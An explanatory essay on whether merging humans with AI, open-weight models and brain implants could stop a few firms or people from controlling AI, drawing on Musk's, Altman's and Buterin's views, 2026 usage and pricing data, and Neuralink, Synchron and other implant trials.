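If residents own the machines their AIs run on and anyone can inspect the software, an attacker can no longer reach every mind in the implant city through one supplier, and its residents keep their advantages against the general. The same change protects the screen city nearly as well without surgery, so most of the protection in both cities comes from ownership. Since Musk's worry was about people who control AI, the takeover through the supplier is the more important test, and merging makes that takeover easier unless the residents control the link.

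### Altman's merge into one team

Altman also thought a merge was "probably our best-case scenario", but for a different reason. In *The Merge* (2017), he argued that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will come into conflict. He wanted humans and AIs to form "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else".

Altman didn't argue that merging would stop a few people from dominating the rest. Musk's augmented people stay separate and check one another, whereas Altman hopes everyone will be on the same side, so no checks will be needed. People on the same side can still have a leader, and Altman didn't discuss who would choose one. He did ask for worldwide coordination, and warned that it doesn't happen quickly.

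Altman's merge also requires much less technology. He wrote that people could put electrodes in their brains, or "could all just become really close friends with a chatbot". By that definition, both the imaginary cities have merged, and so have many people in 2026.

His examples of a merge already under way count against Musk's version. He wrote that phones tell people what to do, feeds determine how they feel, and the algorithms behind them optimize for "what their creators tell them to optimize for". He said he found their influence very hard to resist. If that was the beginning of the merge, it gave the people who built the feeds more influence over everyone else. Closer coupling might reverse that, but the essay doesn't explain how.

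Altman has kept the idea, writing in 2025 that "the merge happens slowly" (The Nation, 2026). Alex Blania, his co-founder at Merge Labs, gave another reason for wanting a merge in January 2026, in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. Blania thinks a brain interface is as important as AGI because it would make AGI "meaningful to us" by widening people's imagination and experience. Another founder, Mikhail Shapiro, said they wanted as many people as possible to be able to use it, but neither founder told Core Memory that it would stop anyone from monopolizing AI.

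Altman's essay also doesn't explain how everyone would come to take part. *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) identifies a "curious assumption" of scale in this way of talking about the future, and uses his essay as the leading example. A partial merge might be enough for Altman's purposes, since some humans would still be on the winning team. But Musk's argument fails without scale, because unaugmented people can't restrain augmented people.

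### Buterin's defensive version

Buterin has thought harder than Musk or Altman about who would own the link. He calls his general position d/acc, or defensive accelerationism, which means speeding up technology, such as better vaccines and stronger encryption, that helps people protect themselves without relying on a central authority. In *My techno-optimism*, he turns to merging after criticizing the two usual plans for superintelligence.

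One plan is to let a single world body build superintelligent AI, but Buterin's polls suggested that people don't trust anyone with that much power. The other is what he calls polytheistic AI, in which many people and companies develop many AIs so that none grows far stronger than the rest. Buterin likes the idea but doubts it would last. Ethereum's developers needed years of deliberate effort to cut the share of the network run by its most popular program from over 70% to under 45%. Superintelligent AIs could improve themselves, so the strongest might quickly get too far ahead for anything to counter it. Even if the AIs stayed in balance, humans would have as little power over them as pets have over their owners.

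He proposes keeping people involved in the AI's decision-making. The first step is tools that let a person and an AI revise a picture or a plan together. Brain interfaces would then cut the time for each exchange from seconds to milliseconds, and eventually people might upload their minds to computers. He argues that human feedback at every step would reduce the temptation to hand high-level planning to the AI, and so reduce the chance that the AI does something nobody wanted.

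He admits that such changes may be irreversible and could give powerful people further advantages, so he wants a security-focused open-source movement to lead the work instead of closed companies. In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers and research organization, he asked whether people wanted Microsoft, Google or Huawei to upload their minds.

This partly supplies the missing premise. Open designs would make it harder for one company to control the link or hide something in it, but they wouldn't give anyone the compute needed to run a superhuman AI or an uploaded mind.

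His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, thought merging was "a false hope", partly because dangerous AI might arrive within five or ten years, too soon for brain interfaces to catch up. He also compared a merged mind to an aircraft built around a live bird, which would only slow the aircraft down. Competition would push people to drop the human part, just as it had pushed them to adopt AI. To prevent that, governments would have to ban AIs that work without people, which he called "a heavy lift".

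Buterin replied that flying is easy to specify, while much of intelligence consists of dealing with other people, which humans evolved to do. Today's AIs are in a sense already modeled on humans, because companies train them on what people have written and filmed. But he conceded that this might hold only in the short term. He also suggested that if brain interfaces became a big industry, it would have money and a motive to argue against AI that is separate from humans. That might make Wiblin's ban more likely, although an industry that helped write the ban would probably want it to suit its own products.

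Wiblin's objection is especially hard to answer given what Buterin says about polytheistic AI. If the human part slows a merged mind down, AIs without people will overtake it. If it doesn't, some merged minds can pull ahead of others just as separate AIs could, and Buterin has not explained what would prevent this. He could answer that a human who pulls ahead is at least still human, which would address his worry about people becoming pets but do little for the people who fell behind.

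His later statements rely less on merging. His follow-up essay "d/acc: one year later" (Buterin, 2025) again favored technology that disperses power over technology that lets a small elite decide for everyone. According to Coinlive, he also proposed making the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable, and building a worldwide "soft pause" into industrial-scale hardware. Someone would have to operate such a pause, so he was accepting some central control in exchange for more time.

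In February 2026, Buterin listed two futures he wanted people to avoid, according to Erdscribe's *Vitalik's Ethereum x AI Vision*. In one, AIs push humans into retirement. In the other, human power structures permanently strip people of power. Merging or uploading remained a long-term possibility for those who want to keep up with much faster minds. For now, he recommended measures such as running AI models on one's own hardware and having them check transactions before one signs, which would make both of the imaginary cities safer. He still wants people closely involved, though. When a developer showed off an autonomous agent that month, he replied that "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs" was bad for the world, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026).

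### Musk's own reservations

Musk was more tentative than his best-known lines suggest. When he described a good future for AI to Altman in 2016, he said he hoped he was predicting it and wasn't advocating it. He called democratizing AI the best alternative he could come up with, and added that "maybe somebody else can come up with a better approach". He likewise called merging "the best outcome I can think of".

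Urban pointed out to Musk in 2017 that even with a very fast link, a person would still think far more slowly than a computer. Musk replied that raising the bandwidth by orders of magnitude would help. "Does it solve all problems? No. But is it directionally correct? Yes," he said, and asked why anyone would go in any other direction.

That defense is reasonable if every step toward merging makes people a little safer, but some steps may not. A link that arrives after one company already dominates AI gives that company a new way to reach its customers. A person can be worse off with a fast connection to an AI that somebody else controls than with a slow one, as in the example of the city whose supplier turned against it. Merging moves in the right direction only if control of the link and the compute spreads along with the implants.

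By 2026 Musk sounded less confident that people would stay in charge. In a July interview with The Economist, summarized by the forum user SmokingJoe in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he expected AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and doubted that humans would still be in control in ten. He suggested that competing labs review one another's most advanced models for a week or two before release, which is again mutual restraint, but among a handful of companies.

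Musk doesn't seem to have given up on merging, since Vance's recent cover story on Neuralink still presents him as believing that humans and machines will become one. But in October he revised an old warning that humanity might turn out to be the "biological bootloader" for machine intelligence, the small program that starts a computer and then has nothing more to do. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could* (2026), he now thinks humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he still has safety concerns. Humanity could succeed in that sense without anyone keeping power over AI.

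## What wide access to AI has done to control over it

In 2015, when OpenAI's founders promised to spread AI widely, the public had little AI to use. Now more than a billion people use a chatbot every week, and even the few people with brain implants still read its answers on a screen. This growth partly tests the founders' idea that spreading AI also spreads power over it. If they were right, the firms that make AI should have lost some of that power by now.

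### A billion users and a few suppliers

OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT in late September 2026, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. Only about one in twelve pays for it, as Faisal reported in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026).

By their own counts, Meta and Google reached a billion monthly users with their assistants even faster, because they put them in products that billions of people already had, such as WhatsApp and Android phones. Company counts can be too high. Google announced 900 million monthly users for Gemini in May, when the research firm Sensor Tower, using one method for every app, estimated 662 million. Either way, much of the new access came through companies that were already among the most powerful in technology.

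Access is still far from universal, even though a chatbot can be free and needs no surgery. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimated that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used AI in the first quarter of the year. The share was 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3% in the United States.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had the strongest models in the spring of 2026 and still do. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many test results into one index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156. All three are closed models, which customers can use only through a service the developer controls.

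### How far open models trail

According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, measured by when each reached the same score. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 152 in April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153 in November 2025.

How far open models lag depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025, but six to seven months for cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting security holes, in October 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. The eight-to-ten-month estimate is probably more accurate, since developers can tune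 a model to public questions, even unintentionally.

Even a ten-month lead is short compared with a patent, which can keep cheap copies of a new medicine off the market for a decade or more. But the length of a lead doesn't show how much a firm could do with it, and AI can change a lot in ten months.

### Who publishes open models

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba now make most of the leading open models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) analyzed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found that Google, Meta and OpenAI had lost much of their dominance there, first to independent developers and community groups and then, in 2025, to Chinese companies as well. The study warned that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models might be the start of a new concentration of market power. It also found that developers were disclosing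 less about their training data, so more people could run a model without knowing what it was trained on.

American companies still release open-weight models. Thinking Machines released a large one called Inkling in July 2026, according to the venture investor Tunguz (2026). On August 5, 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight large language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Two days later it released GPT-5 without publishing the weights. The open model scores 141 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 scores 150. gpt-oss-120b was about as capable as o3-mini, which OpenAI had been selling since January. The release was useful to anyone who wanted a model of their own, and OpenAI kept most of its lead.

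Meta, by contrast, had released the weights of its Llama models since 2023. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025) noted that the company planned to build AGI and release it openly. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a statement on "personal superintelligence", his name for a very capable AI that would help each person pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with centrally directed superintelligence. His vision was close to what OpenAI had promised in 2015, except that he also wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

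Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. It scored higher than any open model in Epoch's table, which lists it as available only through Meta's own service. Tunguz, however, counts Muse Spark among the open releases, and *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) calls Meta's commitment to open weights "undiminished". Epoch's listing is the better guide because it records how people can get each model. If the listing is right, Meta was withholding the weights of its best model within a year of promising everyone a superintelligence of their own.

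Alibaba likewise publishes many of its Qwen models but has offered some of the stronger ones, including Qwen3-Max, only through its own service. Publishing weights is a business decision, and a company can decide differently about its next model.

### What the holder of a model gets

A developer can't take back an open-weight model once others have downloaded it. Meta could close Muse Spark, but it could do nothing about the copies of Llama already on other people's machines.

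Users can lose access to a closed model overnight. *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (Vercel, 2026) reports that an export-control suspension made Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 unavailable for three weeks, until July 1, 2026. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs a gateway that passes its customers' requests to many labs' models. When Fable 5 came back, its daily use there returned to almost exactly the old level, but nine in ten of the teams using it were new. Many earlier customers had apparently found something else and stayed with it. Although they coped with losing the model, they had no say in the suspension. A government could forbid people to use a model they had downloaded, but it would have to find every copy to enforce the ban.

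Someone who dislikes what a company trained its AI to refuse or recommend can also train an open model further until it behaves differently. They can run it in private too. Frank Nagle, an economist at MIT and the Linux Foundation, says companies often fear that an open model will expose their data, but they can run it on their own servers so that the data never leaves, as Eastwood reports in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that military and intelligence agencies need open weights for the same reasons, and because a closed model leaves them dependent on a vendor who might interrupt the service during an operation.

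People still need a computer big enough to run the model. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, nearly a hundred times the 16 gigabytes in a typical laptop. Most people who use a model that large therefore rent it from a company, which can refuse to serve them. They can look for another host, since anyone with the hardware may offer the same model. Small models offer more independence because people can run them on their own computers. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card, the kind in a good gaming computer, trailed the best AI by a year or less.

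Having a model's weights doesn't give someone the next version either. In July 2026, 81% of the tokens (the word fragments by which firms measure AI use) on Vercel's gateway went through models that had not been on it six months earlier. Nobody can withdraw a model from someone who has its weights, but soon few people want that model, and its holder has to wait for someone who can afford to train a better one and chooses to publish it.

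### Use has spread faster than revenue

Two marketplaces, Vercel's gateway and OpenRouter, publish figures on usage of open and closed models. OpenRouter lets software developers reach many models through a single account. The OpenRouter figures below include estimates from *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens. The latest Vercel figure comes from Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

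| Marketplace and date | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May–September 2025 | about 20% | about 4% | Eastwood |
| OpenRouter, late 2025 | about 33% | not given | *State of AI* |
| OpenRouter, June 2026 | 69% | not given | Tunguz |
| Vercel, April 2026 | 11% | under 4% | Vercel |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | under 4% | Vercel |
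| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% | Vercel |
| Vercel, August 22, 2026 | 62% | not given | Constellation Research |

Open models now account for much of the usage in both marketplaces but little of the revenue, mainly because they are cheaper. In 2025 a million tokens on OpenRouter cost an average of $1.86 from a closed model and 23 cents from an open one.

Neither marketplace represents AI use as a whole. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) notes that OpenRouter's buyers want to be able to switch. OpenRouter's figures exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and the labs' own consumer products, including ChatGPT, which has 1.2 billion weekly users. The shift is much smaller among American businesses overall. The share of AI-buying firms that paid for a platform offering open and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.1% in July, according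 to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026), which used data from the payments company Ramp.

### What firms can still charge and forbid

An optimist can make a good case from these figures that a supplier can't dictate to customers it can lose so quickly. Google's share of the tokens on Vercel's gateway fell from nearly 40% in April 2026 to 11% in July, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1% to a quarter. The average price of a token on the gateway fell by 13.6% in July because customers switched models. Vercel calculates that it would hardly have changed if they had kept June's mix of models.

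Open models also limit what a firm can forbid. If a closed model refuses a request, an open model that accepts it will probably be available a few months later. Aguirre considers this "virtually guaranteed", because people can remove the safeguards from any model whose weights they hold. He is warning about dangerous uses, but the same reasoning applies when a firm wants to stop people from criticizing it.

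The founders' 2015 fear that Google would build powerful AI alone has not come true either. Google now has at least two rivals of about equal strength, and the Chinese companies are not far behind.

Spending on AI is still concentrated in a few labs, which is evidence against the optimistic view that wide access disperses control. In July Anthropic charged on average 4.4 times as much per token as the other labs on Vercel's gateway, and still took 65% of all spending there. The four largest labs together took 89%, their lowest share in the seven months Vercel had measured. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the newest Chinese open models can do many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic's annualized revenue past $65 billion. So far, that ability has not won open models most of the business.

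Habit is part of the explanation. In a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that has invested in Anthropic, only 11% of business teams had changed their AI supplier in the year to mid-2025, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier (*Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*, National Law Review, 2025). Nagle told Eastwood that companies build so much around a closed model that leaving it is costly, even where an open one would be cheaper in the long run.

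Market shares also don't reflect most of the control over AI. OpenAI alone decided what to train GPT-5 to do and which weaker model to give away. Meta's users, a billion of them by its own count, had no vote on whether Muse Spark would be open. People who dislike such decisions can go elsewhere, which has some value, but they can't take part in making them. Of the kinds of democratization that Seger and colleagues distinguish, the use of AI has spread widely and the ability to modify it has spread to people with the skill and hardware, but a say over the rules has barely spread.

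Open models are already a strong defense against a firm overcharging people or cutting them off from ordinary AI. They are a weak defense against a firm using its best model to dominate others, because they guarantee people something like last year's best AI but don't limit what the firm can build for itself.

### The precedent of Linux

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, doubts that open models will do much against concentrated power. He compares them to operating systems, which Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate even though open alternatives have existed for decades. Musk had taken Linux, the best-known of these alternatives, as his model for OpenAI.

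Linux has a better record than the comparison suggests. It runs most of the world's web servers, and a company that uses it needs nobody's permission to keep its website going. If Microsoft had controlled servers as it once controlled desktop computers, it would have had far more power over the internet. But that freedom went mainly to organizations with engineers. Google built Android on Linux's free core, and on most Android phones, Google or the phone's maker controls the app store and updates. Open models could easily go the same way, with companies using them to avoid depending on suppliers while the public gets them inside products that somebody else runs.

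Open AI projects also depend more on rich sponsors than Linux ever did, which supports Aguirre's argument. Volunteers can improve Linux a few lines at a time, each on an ordinary computer. They can adapt an existing AI model in much the same way, but training a new one from scratch takes a great many expensive chips running together.

Aguirre wants governments first to stop companies from building AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than humans. He also wants public and nonprofit organizations to develop AI, and AI assistants to have a legal duty to put their users' interests ahead of their developers'. Such a duty would give people without engineers a protection that open weights don't, but only if a court or regulator could tell when an assistant had broken it.

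### Access without merging

Musk could say that all this supports him, since he never thought access was enough for people who still had to type. If he is right, the firms should still control AI after a decade in which people used it through keyboards and screens, and they largely do.

Slow typing explains very little about who gained control over AI as access widened. OpenAI decides how to train ChatGPT because it holds the weights, no matter how users send their requests. People who did gain some control got it by downloading a model, and their connection to it was no faster than before.

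A better reply from supporters of merging is that the behavior of a billion people with chatbots doesn't show how a billion augmented people would behave. Nothing since 2015 has tested whether augmented people would be too capable for any firm to exploit, or would fight harder to keep their AIs. We also have no world without mass access to compare with this one. Power over AI might have become more concentrated if fewer people had been using it, since users' fees help pay for the rivals that now limit Google's power.

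The clearest limit on AI firms so far has been that customers can leave. On Vercel's gateway, they can do so by changing one line of code, yet most businesses in Menlo's survey stayed with their supplier. Merging could weaken this limit, because an implant tied to a single supplier would make leaving much harder.

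## Whether everyone could be linked in time

Musk's argument requires that everyone who wants a link to an AI can get one soon enough to matter. In almost three years, Neuralink has put implants in a little over 30 people. Linking even a billion people would take about 30 million times as many implants, and the device would have to give healthy people an ability they don't already have.

### Implants and approvals in late 2026

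Neuralink had 12 recipients in September 2025 and 21 in January 2026, according to a Reuters report quoted by Human Progress. Its trials have focused on people with spinal injuries and ALS. On November 25, 2026, the company said the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had let it begin LINK, a trial open to some people with ALS. Neuralink calls LINK the first US pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface. A company usually needs a pivotal trial before it can ask to sell a device. Silverman notes that the implant is still experimental. Researchers will follow the participants for 24 months, according to AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026).

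Synchron, another American company, avoids opening the skull. Doctors pass its Stentrode, a mesh tube carrying electrodes, through the jugular vein into a blood vessel in the brain. In June the company was preparing a pivotal trial of its own, according to Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026). But on November 12 it paused enrollment in its trial of a second-generation Stentrode because of problems with the wire connecting the electrodes to electronics elsewhere in the body. Huxiu's *融资3.45亿美元后，最“微创”的脑机Synchron卡在引线上* (2026) reports that the company had found no safety hazard and that the FDA had not asked for the pause. Ten people received the first version, and one has used it for more than five years. Synchron's surgery is probably the easiest to imagine millions of people accepting, so the delay matters for mass use.

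Paradromics is developing an implant to restore speech. Precision Neuroscience makes a thin film of electrodes that lies on the brain's surface. The FDA cleared the film for sale in 2025, but only for up to 30 days of use.

China has gone further by approving an implant for sale. On March 13, 2026, its regulator approved Neuracle Technology's NEO implant for adults with spinal cord injuries in the neck, according to Live in the Future. NEO's electrodes rest on the membrane around the brain without piercing it, and help paralyzed people grasp objects with a powered glove. In 2025, seven Chinese government bodies published a plan for the industry, with targets for 2027 and 2030. A national program could roll out a useful implant faster than companies working alone, but NEO only treats a particular injury.

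### How fast the links are

Researchers often score a link in bits per second, which combines how quickly and how accurately someone picks targets on a screen. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. In October 2026 Neuralink announced that a participant had reached 11.32 bits per second, which it said was better than most people without motor impairments can do (Antipov, *Рекорд мозга. Neuralink заявила*, 2026). Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) puts ordinary mouse use at 8 to 10 bits per second.

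In 2017, the year Musk explained his plan to Urban, the best result in a Stanford study was 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. The record has roughly tripled in nine years, though the comparison is rough because laboratories use different tasks. The figure of more than 200 bits per second in Paradromics' *Think Fast* is a benchmark of how much information the company's device can carry, and doesn't mean that a person can direct a computer that fast.

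The figures for words below come from Tesla North, Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, and 江流川 (2026), *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*.

| Method and group | Words per minute | Word errors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing by attempted finger movements, BrainGate | 22 | 1.6% | Scientific American |
| Typing by imagined finger movements, Neuralink | 40 | not given | Tesla North |
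| Attempted speech, Stanford, 2023 | 62 | 23.8% | 江流川 |
| Attempted speech, UC San Francisco, 2023 | 78 | not given | 江流川 |
| Attempted speech, Neuralink, October 2026 | 75 | 5.8% | 江流川 |

The latest Neuralink result comes from one person with ALS in the first week after surgery. The company hasn't explained whether 75 was a top speed or an average, or whether the participant chose the words freely. The best evidence of everyday usefulness comes from a man with ALS whom Card and colleagues studied. He used his speech implant at home for more than 3,800 hours and works full time, according to *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026).

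### What can go wrong

Some of the threads in Arbaugh's brain pulled out in the weeks after his operation. His cursor speed fell from 8 bits per second to as little as 3, according to Live in the Future. Popular Science reported that only 10 to 15% of his electrodes were working, compared with 39% in the second recipient.

As of January 2026, Neuralink had recorded no serious adverse events among its 21 participants, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants*. That is encouraging, but the group is very small. Even if each recipient had a one-in-eight chance of such an event, a group of 21 would have none about 6% of the time. If a billion people received implants, a serious complication affecting one in a thousand would harm a million.

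*Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) reviews the evidence for electrodes inside the brain, on its surface and in its veins. Reported problems include neurological and wound complications around the time of surgery, changes in the devices' materials, and the loss of functions that participants had come to depend on. The studies are small, sometimes count the same people twice, and often follow participants too briefly. Tu warns against treating any of the designs as generally safe. These risks may be worth taking for someone who can't speak, but a regulator would have to judge them very differently for a healthy office worker.

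### Restoring an ability and raising one

Every result in the table restored an ability lost to disease or injury. Tesla North gives 140 words a minute as a conversational speed, so a healthy person who swapped talking for the fastest of these implants would communicate at a little over half the usual rate. The record cursor would beat an ordinary mouse by between 13 and 42%, but that gain is far short of the abilities that Musk's argument requires. The record-holder is also a trial participant with a disability, who had a different reason to accept surgery than a healthy person would.

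No trial seems to have shown that an implant improves a healthy person's abilities. The closest case may be a 2018 experiment by Robert Hampson and colleagues, who stimulated the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, with patterns based on each patient's own brain activity. Performance on memory tests improved by about a third. But the patients had epilepsy and already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

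Sumner Norman, a co-founder of Merge Labs, told Core Memory that restoration and augmentation "live on a continuum", because the same technologies that restore lost functions will eventually create new ones. That is plausible for the hardware, but a paralyzed man's motor cortex still produces the signals for moving his hand, and the implant sends them around the injury. Nobody's brain produces a comparable signal for an ability that humans have never had. At most, a brain may learn to use a new input for a narrow task, as the rats with the infrared sensor did.

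Writing to the brain is also behind schedule. In June 2025 Musk expected Neuralink's first vision implant, Blindsight, within six to 12 months. By October 2026 the company had not announced a human recipient, according to AI Shift News' *Neuralink Blindsight*.

One alternative to wires is to lay living neurons on the brain and let them grow connections into it. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes experiments in which Neuralink researchers used light to send signals through such cells, and three of seven mice learned to respond. At Science Corporation, founded by two of the inventors named on the patent, five of nine mice did. The company hopes to test a device in a person within 16 months.

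### Reading the brain without surgery

Surgery might prove unnecessary. Merge Labs is pursuing ultrasound, which can reach several centimeters into the brain, while the electrodes in current implants detect only nearby neurons. Its founders want to add proteins to neurons to make their activity easier to detect with ultrasound. An early device might sit under the skull, on the brain's outer membrane, and a fully external one might follow.

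When Merge announced its plans in January 2026, most of this technology didn't exist in a form usable in a medical device. The company hadn't explained how it would get the proteins into the brain. Core Memory presumes it would need a gene therapy, but no current one spreads widely enough, and making enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. At $200,000 each, treating a billion people would cost $200 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. New medical technologies get cheaper, sometimes enormously, but Merge co-founder Blania expected the work to take "many years", and the company plans to start with patients.

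Ultrasound without added proteins is slow because it follows blood flow, which rises where neurons have been active. *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases* (Zhang, 2026) gives a delay of one to two seconds. That would defeat Buterin's purpose, which was to get each exchange down to milliseconds, though it might be fine for choosing a song. The paper also describes systems that both read and alter brain activity as still at the proof-of-concept stage. It's unclear whether years of exposure would be safe.

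Other groups are trying to reach the brain without surgery. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) presents a detailed three-dimensional image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, made without opening the skull. Aleph has not yet decoded a thought from such an image. Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million in October for its own ultrasound device that requires no surgery (Constantin, 2026, in *‘The pieces are finally in place’*).

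*From Brain Waves to Words* describes how Meta decoded text from brain activity without surgery. In the original 2025 experiments, healthy volunteers typed on a keyboard while a large magnetic scanner recorded their brain activity, and an AI tried to work out what they had typed. The volunteers gained no speed because they still had to type the text themselves.

### Musk's forecast of 2017

In April 2017, Musk forecast that people without disabilities could be using a link in eight to ten years, a period that ends next spring. That date now looks unreachable, partly because of regulators, but also because Neuralink hasn't finished showing that its implant works reliably for people who are paralyzed, and it has no product that would make a healthy person more capable.

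He had also told Urban that the company was aiming to sell a product for certain severe brain injuries in about four years, around 2021. Neuralink first operated on a person in 2024 and still has nothing on sale. Both forecasts were too optimistic by years, as forecasts about medical devices often are. Still, people who dismissed the whole project in 2017 were wrong to expect nothing from it. Neuralink now has a device that some participants use all day, including a medical student who uses his for up to 17 hours.

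### A billion operations

Suppose a safe implant that healthy people wanted went on sale tomorrow. At 10,000 operations a day, giving it to a billion people would take about 274 years. At a million a day, it would take just under three years, and reaching all eight billion people would take about 22 years.

Cataract removal, among the most common operations in the world, often takes less than half an hour and doesn't require opening the skull. Surgeons perform roughly 20 to 30 million a year, and at that pace a billion implants would take 33 to 50 years. Laser eye surgery is a closer comparison in one respect, because most of its patients could manage with glasses, and surgeons perform only a few million of those procedures a year. Cochlear implants, the most successful devices that write to the nervous system, took about four decades to reach a million.

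Implants also wear out. If each lasted ten years, a billion users would need 100 million replacements a year, more than three times the number of cataract operations.

Supporters can point out that no one has ever tried to automate surgery on this scale. Neuralink is working on a more automated procedure, including a way to insert its threads through the brain's outer membrane without first cutting it open. If one robot could treat ten people a day, a million operations a day would take 100,000 robots, and factories make far more cars than that every week. It would be harder to provide enough operating rooms, anesthetists, and staff to treat infections and bleeds at any hour.

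Neuralink's growth so far gives a more generous estimate. Its number of recipients rose from one in January 2024 to about 30 in November 2026, doubling every seven months on average. At that rate, another 25 doublings would bring the total to a billion around 2041. But growth slowed in 2026, and at that year's rate, reaching a billion would take about 40 years. Neither estimate deserves much weight, since both extend a trend from a few dozen trial participants to a large part of humanity.

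### The pace of AI

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR mostly uses software tasks. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks.

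If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about tenfold each year and a hundredfold during the 24 months for which researchers will follow each participant in LINK. Twenty-seven hours would become 2,700, or more than a year of full-time work. This gives a sense of how much AI can change during one medical trial, although the trend may well not hold for that long, and a time horizon doesn't measure whether one company could dominate everyone else.

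Musk forecasts that AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence by about mid-2031, which leaves very little time. To link a billion people by then, surgeons would have to perform a million operations a day from about October 2028, when LINK would still be following its first participants. Someone who expects such an AI in 2050 has much more time, but less reason to think that everyone needs an implant soon.

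### Two ways the link could come sooner

AI may speed up work on brain interfaces, and there are already signs of this. Neuralink trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of participants' brain recordings, and some decoders then worked for weeks instead of days. Antipov reports that some users needed about ten minutes of calibration a week instead of ten minutes a day. *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) used data from more than one species to improve the decoding of human speech. Better AI could later design electrodes, proteins and surgical robots, perhaps much faster than people can.

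Some of the delay comes from biology, though. The neurons that Neuralink put on the brains of mice took about four weeks to behave like ordinary cortex. Finding out whether an implant still works after five years takes five years, unless a regulator accepts a prediction instead, as a frightened government might.

If inventing the link takes a vastly superhuman AI, some person or company will have that AI before anyone has the link. Everyone else would get the link only if that person or company chose to share it. OpenAI's founders had the same difficulty with their plan to win first and distribute afterwards.

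The other possibility is a wearable that spreads like phones. It would avoid nearly all the limits that surgery places on how many people could be linked. Manufacturers ship more than a billion smartphones a year, about three million a day, and ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years. If someone invented a cap that let an AI and a brain exchange ideas directly, a billion people could probably own one within a few years.

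This is the best reason to think that mass merger could happen quickly, so Merge Labs' work matters more to Musk's argument than Neuralink's patient numbers do. But phones spread fast after they had become useful, and no one has built the cap yet. Today's wearables can read a little from the brain and write almost nothing to it, so making a billion of them would only give people weak links to AI.

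### How many people would accept a link

In November 2021 the Pew Research Center asked more than 10,000 American adults about a brain chip that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) reports that 20% said they would want one and 78% said they would not. It also reports that 56% thought widespread use would be a bad idea for society, while 13% thought it would be a good one. People were much more favorable toward medical uses, and about half said the chips would be more acceptable if they didn't require surgery.

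Pew surveyed only one country, about a device that didn't exist, before ChatGPT came out and before Neuralink had operated on anyone. Attitudes could change quickly if friends and colleagues had implants and were happy with them. Even if attitudes stayed the same, a fifth of the world's adults is more than a billion people, so a shortage of volunteers wouldn't hold up the first decades of a surgical rollout.

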